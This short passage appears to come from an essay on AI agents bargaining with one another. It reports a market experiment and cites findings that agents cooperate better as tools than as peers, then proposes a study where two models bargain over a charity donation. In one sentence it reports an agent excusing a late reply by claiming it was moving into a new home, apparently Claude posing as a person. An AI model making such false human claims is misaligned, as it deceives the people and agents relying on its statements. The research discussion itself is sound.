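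One purchase in that market came closer to reflecting an agent's own preference. An employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. But the agent may have been playing a role. Another agent in the same experiment explained a late reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home, and Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person online.

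Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and responses. They have more trouble treating one another as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, which is the relationship bargaining theory assumes.

Researchers could test a conflict of values directly by asking two models to compare the same outcomes many times, with different wordings and orders, and keeping only the comparisons on which the models reliably disagree. The models could then bargain over a decision that affects those outcomes, such as how to divide a real donation between two charities. The researchers would also need to have each model choose between lotteries, since rankings alone don't determine Nash's solution.
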